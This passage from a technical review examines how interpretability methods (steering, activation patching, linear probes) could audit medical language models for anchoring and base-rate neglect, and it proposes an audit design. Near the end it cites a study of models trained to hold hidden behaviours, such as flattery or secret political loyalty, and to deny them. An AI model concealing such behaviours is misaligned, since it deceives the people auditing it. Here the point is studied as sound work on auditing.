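The average difference across all the activations pointed in a similar direction from layer 26 to layer 35, but the features behind it varied. Only about half of the top 100 features at layer 26 were also among the top 100 at layer 27. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the bias is spread over many features, and that the model routes around any that researchers remove. The failed intervention is stronger evidence for the spread than for the rerouting. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so a feature's number at one layer may not refer to the same concept at the next.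 The features with the largest differences may also have responded to the extra sentence without affecting the decision.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside medicine. It used steering to show that information about race affected mortgage decisions, but found no feature for race with sparse autoencoders. An auditor who searches only for a recognisable "anchoring feature" could therefore miss a bias.

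Subtracting the whole average difference worked better than removing features. These are the best results for a single steering direction and for two directions, each matched to a different group of prompts:

| | Biased answers corrected | Correct answers kept when there was no hint |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, layer 29 | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| Two directions, layer 29 | 29.2% | 73% |

Steering had almost no effect before layer 20 and its effect peaked at layer 29, which suggests where an intervention works. However, the researchers calculated the steering directions from the same 135 cases they tried to correct, so the effect may be smaller on new cases. They also report no comparison with steering by the same amount in random directions.

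Steering with one direction corrected about 30 answers, or 2.3% of the full question set, but spoiled 8.8% of the answers the model got right without a hint. Steering with two directions spoiled 27% of them. If those losses hold for ordinary questions, leaving the steering on all the time would spoil more answers than it corrected.

Steering only when there is a hint would reduce that drawback. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses detectors on the user's latest message to set the strength of two steering directions, one for false claims and one for pressure. But a chief complaint normally contains no false claim and puts no pressure on the model, so these detectors probably wouldn't respond to it.

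### Changing the patient's sex and leaving the text alone

Activation patching can also change a fact about the patient. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. They took the activations for the word "Male" at one middle layer of another run and copied them into the position of the disease's name. The patch failed at normal strength, but at double strength it made every patient male and left the rest of the description largely unchanged. Activations from "prostate" also worked when scaled up. Race was harder to change, and seemed to involve more layers and tokens.

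They then tested whether the patch affected a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, replaced words that revealed the patient's sex, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "Female" patched in than with "Male". The gap between "Black" and "White" was 8.25 points, though it varied considerably with the wording of the question.

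Neither gap is necessarily an error, because a patient's group can be a legitimate base-rate cue. Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which depression was diagnosed more often in women and in Black adults. A model that ignored group completely could show base-rate neglect. To judge whether a gap of 3.5 points is an error, we would need to know the correct gap for patients like these. Diagnosis rates may not show it, since doctors may miss depression more often in some groups than in others.

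The patient descriptions suggest how far off a model's base rates might be. About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, so in a population with equal numbers of each sex, the disease is about 3.2 times as common in women as in men. In OLMo's descriptions, 94% of the patients were women, which would imply a ratio of about 16. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the real figure of 64% implies a ratio of 1.8, and the model's 98% implies a ratio of 49. If the model used the ratios implied by its descriptions in diagnosis, it would give the patient's sex far too much weight. But example patients may not reflect the rates a model has learned, because a writer who always describes the most typical patient will choose a woman every time, even if they know the correct percentage.

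Patching can also overstate the size of an effect. When the researchers stated the patient's group in the prompt instead, the gap between the sexes was 3.6 points, almost the same as with patching, but the gap between Black and white patients was 4.3 points, about half the patched gap. Doubling the strength of the patch may have exaggerated the effect of race.

In another medical task, switching off a few neurons had an effect much like changing the base rate. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studied models that judge from speech audio whether the speaker has cognitive impairment. In three of five models, switching off a small set of neurons shifted decisions towards one answer but largely preserved the ranking of patients from least to most likely to be impaired. Changing the base rate does the same, because it multiplies every patient's odds by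 the same amount. But a change in how readily the model answers "impaired" would also have this effect, and the decisions alone don't show which of the two changed.

### From an irrelevant number to a chief complaint

The slot-machine experiment works because the number should have no effect, so any effect it has through the circuit is bias. A colleague's opinion deserves some weight, and a chief complaint deserves a lot, so part of their effect may be justified.

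Suppose a patient in the 20% clinic has a complaint with a likelihood ratio of 9. The probability of disease should rise to 69%, but a model outputs 90%, as if the ratio were 36. On a logarithmic scale, about 61% of the complaint's effect is correct and 39% is excess. A circuit found by comparing the case with and without the complaint would carry both parts. Its recovery score could be 0.95 without revealing the excess, and switching the circuit off would remove the correct part too.

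Patching can trace the correct use of a cue as well as its misuse. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), the "anchor" was a year that determined the right answer to a factual question. Copying the subject's activations from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another moved the prediction towards the fact for the first year. The experiment looked much like one on bias, although the model was using relevant information properly.

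A finding's role also depends on the diagnosis being considered. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) sorts findings by whether they support that diagnosis, count against it, change its prior plausibility, support a competitor or are irrelevant. A history of heart failure makes heart failure more plausible in a breathless patient before anyone has examined them. The triage notes that Ly and colleagues studied contained this information, and a model that gave it no weight would also be wrong.

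Anchoring in a model could come from a weak connection between later findings and the answer, rather than an overactive pathway from the complaint. The anchored judge in the earlier examples, for instance, responded correctly to the first test but gave the second only half its proper weight. Circuit methods find the connections that carry an effect, so they are poorly suited to finding one that is too weak.

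The probability a model gives after the complaint can't settle the matter either. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that two models can give the same answer now and respond differently to the next piece of evidence. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of earlier observations had as much influence as a few dozen observations written out individually, whether it covered 8 or 64. The experiment wasn't medical, but a triage note is also a summary. If models treat triage notes the same way, a nurse's hasty guess could influence them as much as a careful assessment.

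A better comparison would keep the evidence the same and change only its position, which should again have no effect. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of scientific evidence at four positions among neutral text. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 gave odds about 17% higher when the evidence came first than when it came later, and the difference fell to about 4% in a trained version. Early information may have more influence partly because of how these models process text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained different kinds of network to recall lists. A network that generates output one step at a time favoured the first items, while T5, which can read in both directions, did not.

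Tracing an order effect would be harder than tracing the slot-machine number. The two prompts no longer match token by token, so a researcher has to decide which activations correspond. In real notes, the order can also be informative, because patients tend to start with what worries them most.

Some anchoring also happens between one reading of the text and the next, through the questions a model chooses to ask. *CLIMB* followed consultations in which four open models chose their own questions. The opening diagnosis started 8 percentage points more probable than an equally severe second condition, and the lead had grown to 16 points when the model stopped asking, although both figures are imprecise. The researchers calculated these probabilities in a fresh run that saw only the transcript and not the model's own hypotheses, so the growing lead came from the evidence the model had chosen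 to collect. Even if a circuit handled every finding correctly, the diagnosis would still be skewed when the questions were.

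## How could an internal audit for the two errors be built?

To explain why models use later evidence badly in triage, Srirag and colleagues suggest training linear probes at every checkpoint and patching activations between the first checkpoint and the last. Both methods would need more triage conversations than the researchers had.

The following design applies the same idea to diagnosis. It is a proposal, put together from methods that researchers have tested separately and mostly outside medicine. An auditor with access to a model's activations would work in five steps:

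1. Generate patients from known base rates and likelihoods, so that each case has a reference posterior, the correct probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. Write matched versions of each case that differ in only one respect.
3. Train probes to decode the model's belief after each finding.
4. Compare the decoded belief with the model's output probabilities and its written differential.
5. Patch activations to test whether the belief affects the answer.

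### Patients with a known answer

Simulated patients are better for this audit than real ones. If a case leaves out information the model needs, such as the base rate, the auditor can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or made its own assumption about what was missing. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic problems for this reason.

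For *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) simulated about 1.3 million patients, each with one of 49 diseases that cause coughs, sore throats or breathing problems. They drew each patient's age, sex and disease first, then the symptoms and medical history, mostly independently of each other. That makes Bayes' rule easy to apply, because an auditor can multiply the likelihoods of separate findings.

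The dataset includes a differential diagnosis for each patient, but an auditor can't use it as the reference posterior. The differentials came from a commercial rule-based system, and the researchers rescaled its scores to add up to 1. They also discarded patients whose true disease was missing from the system's list.

The probabilities used to generate the patients are proprietary, so the auditor has to estimate them from the records. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated them by counting how often each disease occurred and how often each finding occurred with it. *CLIMB* reports 1,025,602 training records. That is about 21,000 per disease on average, enough to count separately by sex and broad age group. The auditor can then check the estimates on other records, where about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of a disease should have it.

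The base rates in DDXPlus are deliberately unrealistic. Fansi Tchango and colleagues limited every disease's rate to between 10% and 100%, because three common conditions would otherwise have made up more than half of the patients. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 each year got the same rate as one that affects one in ten. A model that used the real rates would differ from the reference posterior without neglecting base rates, so the prompt has to state the dataset's rates.

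The cases also become easy quickly. Zhou and colleagues' system named the right disease in about 96% of its test patients after fewer than four questions. The base rate hardly matters when the evidence is so strong, so an audit of base-rate neglect should give the model only a few weak findings per case.

*SimSUM* (Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester, 2024) is a smaller dataset built from a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions cause which findings. The network's probabilities are all published, so an auditor doesn't need to estimate them. An expert chose the probabilities for pneumonia, the common cold and their symptoms. GPT-4o then wrote notes for 10,000 simulated patients without being given the diagnosis. The dataset marks where each symptom appears in the note, so an auditor knows where to take a reading.

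The network also shows why a finding's likelihood ratio can't be treated as fixed. Pneumonia causes a cough with probability 0.85, a cold with probability 0.7, and causes outside the network with probability 0.07. A patient has no cough only if every cause that is present fails to produce one. For a patient with no cold and no other listed cause:

P(cough if pneumonia) = 1 − (0.93 × 0.15) ≈ 0.86

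P(cough if no pneumonia) = 0.07

The cough therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 12 for pneumonia. If the patient is known to have a cold, the two probabilities become 0.96 and 0.72, and the ratio falls to 1.3. An auditor who used 12 for this patient too would conclude that a model had ignored the cough even when the model had weighed it correctly.

Rabaey and colleagues warn that their data lack the complexity of real records and shouldn't be used to evaluate a model's clinical performance. GPT-4o may also have added details that hint at a diagnosis. If so, the posterior calculated from the network doesn't exactly match the evidence in the note. An auditor can avoid this by writing the findings in fixed sentences, though this makes the notes less realistic.

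#### Stating the base rate

A base rate has to refer to a specific group. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) could not directly compare the disease priors in two networks because one set described the general population and the other described only people who were ill. A 2% prior can lead to very different posteriors depending on whether it means 2% of all people or 2% of patients who come to a clinic with a cough.

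The group should also be large, because a model that moves away from a rate based on five patients may be reasoning correctly. The coin-tossing task in *Same Answer, Different Future* gives the formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If one of a clinic's last five patients had a disease, the same formula puts the next patient's probability at 2/7, or 29%, rather than 20%. If 200 of the last 1,000 had it, the formula gives 20.1%.

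### Changing one thing at a time

Each case needs several versions. The table uses the two clinics and the test from the earlier examples, with likelihood ratios of 9 for a positive result and 1/9 for a negative one:

| Matched set | What differs between versions | Correct effect on the odds of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The stated base rate is 2% or 20% | 12.25 times as high at 20% |
| Order | The same findings come in a different order | None |
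| Late finding | The last test is positive or negative | 81 times as high if positive |
| Neutral addition | One version has an extra sentence that favours no diagnosis | None |

The last set shows how much extra wording alone changes the answers, so that the auditor doesn't count such changes as bias.

The audit could model its late finding on a diagnosis experiment in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026). Ling took cases that a model had got wrong and added either the most useful finding it had missed or another finding from the same case. Adding the most useful finding corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding the other one. Adding it after twelve requests for information rather than one made no clear difference.

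That doesn't rule out anchoring, because each diagnosis came from a fresh request that didn't include the model's earlier diagnoses. A model may stick to a diagnosis mainly because it has already written it down. The audit should therefore run each case twice, once with the model's earlier answers in the conversation and once without.

### Decoding the model's belief, not the probe's

A linear probe trained on reference posteriors may do the Bayesian calculation itself, and so hide a model's base-rate neglect.

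The auditor can guard against this by training the probe on cases that all state the same base rate, say 10%, and differ only in their findings. Reading the model's stored base rate then wouldn't improve the probe's predictions, so a penalty on unnecessary weights should keep the probe from using it. If the decoded belief still rises when a test case states 20% and falls when it states 2%, the model, rather than the probe, has probably combined the base rate with the findings.

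If the decoded belief doesn't change when the base rate does, the model may have neglected the base rate, or it may represent the effect of base rates along a different direction from the effect of findings. A second probe, trained on cases with varying base rates, can show whether the model represents base-rate information at all. Only patching can test whether the model uses that information.

#### Controls for the probe

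A probe can also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which studied grammar and word meaning, tested for this with control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. When the same words appear in training and test texts, a probe can do well on the control task by remembering each word's label, so the researchers made sure the two sets shared no labelled words.

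For diagnosis, the auditor would train a second probe on reference posteriors shuffled among the cases, then test both probes on cases with new diseases and new wording. An ordinary probe has a separate output for each disease, so it has none for a disease missing from its training data. The auditor could instead begin every prompt with two named conditions and train the probe to read the odds of the first against the second. The conditions can then change from case to case, and some can be invented.

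The auditor should also train a simple classifier using only the base rate stated in the text and a list of the findings. If this classifier predicts the reference posterior as well as the probe does, the probe's success is not evidence that the model computed the posterior. Gao and colleagues' sepsis experiment had this problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues made a similar comparison using the original model, before it was trained on flight recommendations.

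#### Where to take the reading

An audit could reasonably read the model's activations at the end of a sentence. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes could recover a simple sentence's subject, verb and object from a language model's activations at the full stop.

But a model may not update its belief after every sentence. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by restricting which parts of the conversation their Bayes-trained model could look back at. Its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it had to carry its conclusions forward from one round to the next, but only to 68% when it could look back at all the earlier rounds but could not build up conclusions along the way. The model seems to have relied more on rereading the evidence than on keeping a running belief. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen models.

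A medical model that works this way might show no sensible belief halfway through a case and still weigh everything correctly at the end. To avoid mistaking this for an error, the auditor can pause a copy of the run after each finding, ask for the diagnosis, and take the reading at the end of the question. Comparing these readings with ones taken without a question would show whether asking the question creates the belief.

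A separate probe should check whether information about the late finding reaches the point where the model answers. Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the later evidence in a triage conversation but fail to integrate it. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 listed the warning signs in the later turns, while the researchers measured the rise in surprisal only in the other four models. An audit should test extraction and integration in the same model. If the probe can read the late finding at the point of answering but the belief hasn't changed, the model took in the finding and gave it too little weight. If the probe can't read it there, the model may have stopped using new evidence, which is closer to premature closure.

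### Three readings of the same patient

The auditor can compare the decoded belief with the model's outputs only if all three readings cover the same diagnoses. For each patient, Ling gave the model a list of 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses, plus "other", and asked it for probabilities that added up to 100%. The list stayed the same as findings arrived, and Ling rejected answers whose total was off by more than one percentage point.

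Ling also tested how stable these probabilities were by repeating the question, rewording it, reordering the candidates and replacing some of them. The answers did not fully meet the experiment's reliability targets, and Ling describes them as readouts rather than direct measurements of what the model believes. An auditor should run the same checks and ignore any difference between readings that is no larger than the difference between two wordings of the same question.

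Ling's lists always included the correct diagnosis, which could suggest a disease the model had never considered. The auditor should therefore ask for the written differential before showing a list. The auditor can then show the list in a copy of the conversation, so that the list can't influence the rest of the run.

To measure output probabilities, the auditor can assign a letter to each candidate diagnosis and record how likely the model is to answer with each letter. Zhou and colleagues scored the names of diseases instead, but those scores can depend on a name's length and style. With letters, a model may favour whichever comes first, so the auditor should shuffle the assignments and average the results.

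The candidates should also be clearly different diseases. A model split evenly between two types of pneumonia looks as uncertain as one split evenly between pneumonia and a heart attack. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by counting closely related diagnoses as adding less uncertainty than unrelated ones. In a simulated case, merging closely related diagnoses is simpler.

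### Measuring the weight on the base rate

To turn these readings into weights, the auditor can extend the formula used earlier for doctors. The full equation, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, also has a weight on the evidence and a constant. (The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds.)

logit(posterior) = a × logit(prior) + b × log(likelihood ratio) + c

Here a is the weight on the base rate, b is the weight on the evidence, and c is a general tendency to favour one answer. Bayes' rule requires a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. A value of a below 1 means base-rate neglect, and a value above 1 means relying on the base rate too much.

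Suppose a probe decodes these beliefs, with the correct values in brackets:

| | 2% clinic | 20% clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 60% (16%) | 75% (69%) |
| Negative test | 14% (0.2%) | 25% (2.7%) |

After a positive test, the decoded log-odds are 0.41 in the first clinic and 1.10 in the second, a difference of 0.69. The log-odds of the two base rates differ by 2.51. So a is 0.69/2.51, or about 0.28, and the base rate has just over a quarter of its proper weight.

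In the 20% clinic, the decoded log-odds are 2.20 lower after a negative test than after a positive one. They should be 4.39 lower, so b is about 0.5. The remaining constant, c, is about 0.38, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.5 in every case.

The constant c helps explain a low value of a. A model that starts from even odds in every clinic has a = 0 and c = 0. One that always uses a remembered base rate of 5% also has a = 0, but its c is −2.94, the log-odds of 5%.

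The auditor can calculate a even if the model has the wrong likelihood ratio, as long as it uses the same one in both clinics, because the ratio cancels out when the auditor subtracts one belief from the other. This separates base-rate neglect from ignorance about the test, which studies of doctors often couldn't do. With more than two diseases, the auditor can apply the equation to the odds between each pair.

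*CogBench* (2024) fitted the same equation to language models' answers in a task of guessing which urn a ball came from. As a rough comparison, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an experiment on people, also not medical. The average weight was 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence, so the subjects neglected the base rate and overreacted to the evidence.

#### Errors that look like neglect

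The prior in the equation should be the base rate stated in the prompt, not one decoded by a probe. A decoded prior contains random error that pulls *a* towards zero, which looks exactly like base-rate neglect. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) had a similar problem because its subjects reported their own priors. It used the actual prior to isolate the part of those reports that wasn't measurement error.

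Probes can also exaggerate or understate how confident a model is. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their probes on conversations where some of the user's choices were random. The decoded beliefs were far too confident, with an error of 0.52 when one choice was random and 0.58 when three were. Shrinking the decoded log-odds to about a fifth of their size cut these errors to 0.08 and 0.06. The researchers suspect the probes caused the overconfidence, because their training data included only conversations without random choices.

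This kind of distortion multiplies a and b by the same amount, so the ratio a/b is more trustworthy than either weight alone. In the example, the ratio is about 0.55, so the base rate counts for roughly half as much as it should relative to the evidence.

The equation cannot detect neglect of how common the finding is. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) adds a weight for this. Someone who neglects it gives a rare finding too little credit compared with a common one. The effect is the same for every diagnosis, so it cancels out of the odds between them. To detect it, an auditor would have to ask about each diagnosis separately, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%.

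### Measuring order effects and early collapse

To test for anchoring, the auditor gives the model the same findings in different orders and compares the decoded probabilities. Suppose some findings favour heart failure and others a blood clot, and the decoded probability of heart failure is 80% when the findings for it come first and 50% when they come last. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, a gap of 1.39, so the odds of heart failure are four times as high when its findings come first. The gap should be zero if the order carries no information.

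Both readings have to come after the last finding, so that the model has seen the same evidence in each order. In one of Ling's experiments, reversing the order of six findings cut accuracy from 70.3% to 44.3%. But these figures average over diagnoses made after one finding, two findings and so on, and the reversal moved the most useful findings to the end. Most of the diagnoses being compared were therefore based on different evidence, so the drop doesn't show that the model weighed the same evidence differently.

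The audit should also compare each case with its own reordered version. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier rounds left the average error in the decoded beliefs unchanged. But an average can stay the same while individual beliefs move in opposite directions, so their test could miss some order effects.

An order effect could come from too much weight on early findings or too little on late ones. To tell which, the auditor can place the same test result first in some cases and last in others, then estimate b for each position. The anchored judge in the earlier examples would have a b of 1 for the first test and 0.5 for the second. A judge who underreacts to all evidence would have a low b in both positions.

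Early collapse means that a model's belief becomes too concentrated too soon. A standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, entropy, is calculated as:

entropy = −(the sum over diagnoses of p × log₂ p)

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. If the reference posterior after two findings gives three diseases 50%, 30% and 20%, its entropy is 1.49 bits. If the decoded belief gives them 90%, 6% and 4%, its entropy is 0.57 bits. The auditor would count this as early collapse because the decoded belief has lower entropy than the reference posterior at the same point in the case. The auditor wouldn't penalise a model for becoming confident after a decisive early finding, because the entropy of the reference posterior would fall too.

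Base-rate neglect can also produce low entropy. In the 2% clinic, the correct belief after a positive test is 16%, which has an entropy of 0.62 bits. A judge who ignores the base rate says 90%, which has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. This would look like early collapse, even though the judge responds fully to later evidence. The auditor can tell base-rate neglect from early collapse by using the matched cases with different base rates.

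Entropy also doesn't show whether a belief is moving towards the right answer. Ling compared the findings a model requested with those it judged most useful after seeing the whole case. Over the first three steps, both sets changed the model's probabilities by similar amounts (0.53 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 8 percentage points with the requested findings and by 30 with those judged most useful.

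An overconfident probe would make every belief look concentrated on one diagnosis, and no ratio corrects for this. If the decoded entropy is too low from the start of the case, the probe is a likely cause. If it becomes too low only after one particular finding, that is better evidence that the model has settled too early.

### Patching between early and late

Copying the activations of the first four turns from an early checkpoint to a late one would change nothing, because later turns can't affect the activations at earlier ones.

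The auditor could instead copy the activations at the question that asks for a diagnosis, since these do change as findings arrive. Copying the last layer at the final token would always restore the early answer, because the model's output is computed directly from that layer. Copying is informative at the earlier layers where the probe can first detect the belief.

To test for anchoring, the auditor would use two cases with different opening complaints and the same later findings. Copying the activations at the opening complaint from one run into the other would show how much of the complaint's effect passes through those positions. The complaint should have some effect, so the auditor would also need to compare the total effect with the reference posterior to measure how much of it is excess.

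A third version implants a belief, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, by mixing in average activations from cases where the disease is very likely. In a trial on 200 flight conversations, replacing the activations completely produced 96% of the changes the new belief called for, but left the recommendation unchanged in only 77% of the cases where it should have stayed the same. An equal mix gave 82% and 85%. An audit should report both numbers, since a strong enough intervention can change almost any answer.

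One control uses random vectors of the same size. Another copies activations between two cases that have the same reference posterior but different findings. If the patch carries only the belief, the answer should stay the same, so a changed answer means the patch has carried something else about the patient.

The results will help locate the error. If patching in the correct belief corrects the answer, the model can use that belief but failed to form it. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not use the belief, or the patch may have missed part of it. The same patch had a clear effect in Gemma, a smaller one in Llama and almost none in Qwen, so a failed patch in one model is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the belief.

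### From simulated patients to real notes

The order test assumes that the order of the findings carries no information. An auditor can make this true in a simulated case by shuffling the findings and telling the model they were shuffled. In real notes the order can be informative, for example when a doctor orders a test because of what an earlier one showed. A model that gives early findings extra weight may therefore be right to do so.

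Missing findings cause a similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues counted an explicit "no" as evidence and ignored anything that nobody had asked about. That is right for a simulated patient if the questions are chosen without knowledge of the answers. But a doctor whose notes don't mention chest pain may have asked about it and heard nothing worth recording, so a model could reasonably treat the omission as weak evidence against chest pain.

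The probe may also fail on real notes because they are longer, messier and full of abbreviations. Poor performance there wouldn't show that the model no longer encodes a probability estimate, since a probe trained on tidy sentences may miss an estimate that is encoded differently. The auditor would have to repeat the controls on real notes, which requires some estimate of the correct probabilities.

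*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) estimated rough probabilities of heart disease and diabetes by grouping real patients with the same characteristics and calculating the share of each group who had the condition. Every group had at least 100 patients. If 16 of 100 have a disease, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 16% from 69%, but not to detect a small error in a model's weights. Grouping patients this way also works only for a handful of characteristics, because hardly any two patients have identical notes.

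## How do internal audits compare with behavioural tests?

The closest comparison is a triage study that measured missed hazards in general, not anchoring or base-rate neglect. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could identify hazards requiring action in 400 short patient cases. The model flagged 65 (45%) of the 144 cases that physicians had judged to contain such a hazard. A linear probe trained on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The paper describes the difference between these two results as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

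If the gap is real, a behavioural test can miss much of the information about a patient that a model represents internally. But how the researchers constructed the cases could explain a good part of the probe's score.

### Hazards, or cases that a physician wrote?

A physician wrote half of the cases for the study. The other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

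| | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that recognised only the source of each case, and labelled every physician-written case a hazard, would be right in 320 of the 400 cases, compared with 281 for the model's answers.

A classifier that used only the source of each case would also have an AUC of about 0.83. In 67.3% of random pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, the hazard is physician-written and the harmless case is real, so the classifier ranks the pair correctly. In 2.2% the sources are reversed and it ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 30.5% both cases have the same source, which counts as half correct, so the AUC is 0.673 + 0.305/2.

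Basu and colleagues report the model's results separately for each source, but not the probe's. Overall, the probe got 385 cases right and 15 wrong. Even if all 15 errors were in physician-written cases, it was right in 92.5% of them, compared with 66% for calling every one a hazard. So the probe learned more than which source a case came from. But the real messages contained only 12 hazards, and the probe could have missed all of them and still made only 15 errors. The result therefore doesn't show that it can find a hazard in a real message.

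It is also unclear how much the model's processing contributed to the result. The AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, fell to its lowest value of 0.954 at layer 3 and peaked at layer 23. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a case, so the first-layer average is little more than a summary of the words in the case. Using the first layer instead of the best one resulted in only three fewer correct classifications. A classifier based only on word counts might do about as well, but the study doesn't include one.

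A logic experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) showed quite a different pattern. The AUC stayed at or below 0.60 through layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16, as one would expect if the model had computed the answer between those layers.

The finding that the model flagged 45% of hazards is also doubtful. Basu and colleagues searched its replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share flagged to 73%, which cuts the gap to 25 points. Both gaps were calculated by subtracting the share of hazards flagged from the probe's AUC, although the two measures aren't on the same scale. The probe had also learned from labelled examples what the physicians counted as a hazard, including 21 privacy problems, while the model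 had only a short prompt.

Some gap probably remains, because the model was right in only 54% of the physician-written cases by the original search. But the data don't support the researchers' description of the model's internal knowledge as "near-perfect".

### Knowledge that the output already reveals

A sound probe would still show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) makes this point about its own probes. The study concerns medical diagnosis, though from images. Two models it tested, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" for all 432 chest X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. This failure could be found by scoring each diagnosis separately, without examining the models' activations.

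Probes could partly detect a collapsed lung in both HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. Some X-rays also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the probes had partly learned to detect the drain. In a third model, Lingshu, the probe's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the researchers counted only collapsed lungs with no visible drain. On a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung itself, the probes reached an AUC of 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL.

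Kale and Bajwa also ranked the first set of X-rays by how strongly each model's output probabilities favoured "yes" over "no". In three of the four models they compared, this worked slightly better than the probe:

| | AUC from output probabilities | AUC from the last-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 0.841 | 0.786 |
| MedGemma | 0.795 | 0.819 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0.641 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.586 | 0.545 |

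So a behavioural test that recorded output probabilities would have picked up about as much as the probe did on these images.

Villuri and colleagues found something similar in their logic experiment. A small model had to judge 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the output probabilities. The model usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid, but "yes" was always more probable than "no". Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In two larger models, the probe's AUC was about 0.01 higher than that of the output probabilities.

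Comparing the output probabilities with a linear probe can help locate a failure. If the output probabilities rank the cases well, the decision threshold is wrong, and changing that one number can fix it. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is lost before the output, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If neither ranks them well, the model has no belief to recover, or at least none that a linear probe can find.

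An auditor should compare a probe with the model's output probabilities, not just its final answers. But moving the decision threshold can't correct base-rate neglect. It is equivalent to adding the same amount to the log-odds in every clinic, so a model that gives the same probability in clinics with 2% and 20% prevalence would still do so.

### Which approach finds more?

The best direct comparison of auditing tools comes from outside medicine. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. A separate language model then investigated each one with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts,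 raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse overall than those three.

This is only indirect evidence about medical bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools which find planted behaviours may not work as well on those that arise naturally. The investigator also didn't know what it was looking for. An auditor testing for anchoring does, and can use that knowledge both to train a probe and to write better behavioural tests.

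The approaches compare as follows for the two errors:

| | Behavioural test | Reading the reasoning | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Wrong answers and probabilities, order effects, neglect of a stated base rate | Findings that the model misreads or leaves out of its argument | Whether the fault lies in the belief or in its use |
| Access | Prompts and answers, ideally with output probabilities | The full reasoning text | Activations, so open weights or the developer's help |
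| Cases | Matched versions, and a reference posterior to measure the size of an error | The same, plus someone to check the text | The same, plus many labelled cases to train the probe |
| Common false alarm | The model reacts to wording or to a legitimate clue | The text mentions an idea that the model rejected | The probe does the calculation itself, or reads the source of the case |
| Relevance to patients | Measures the advice they would get | Indirect | Indirect |

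Writing the cases and running the controls usually takes much more effort than the computing does. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a study of steering, Liu (2026) ran a model on 1,273 medical exam questions in about four hours per set-up, using ordinary data-centre graphics processors. A tester can reuse the same behavioural cases on every new model, but an auditor has to train and check the probes again each time.

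As with a medical test, the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common the flagged problem is. In the triage study, 62 of the 84 physician-written cases that Qwen 2.5 7B flagged contained hazards, compared with 3 of the 21 real messages it flagged, because hazards were much rarer in the real messages. A probe that monitors a model would face the same problem. It would be base-rate neglect for an auditor to test the probe on a set with many errors and expect its flags to be right as often in a clinic where errors are rarer.

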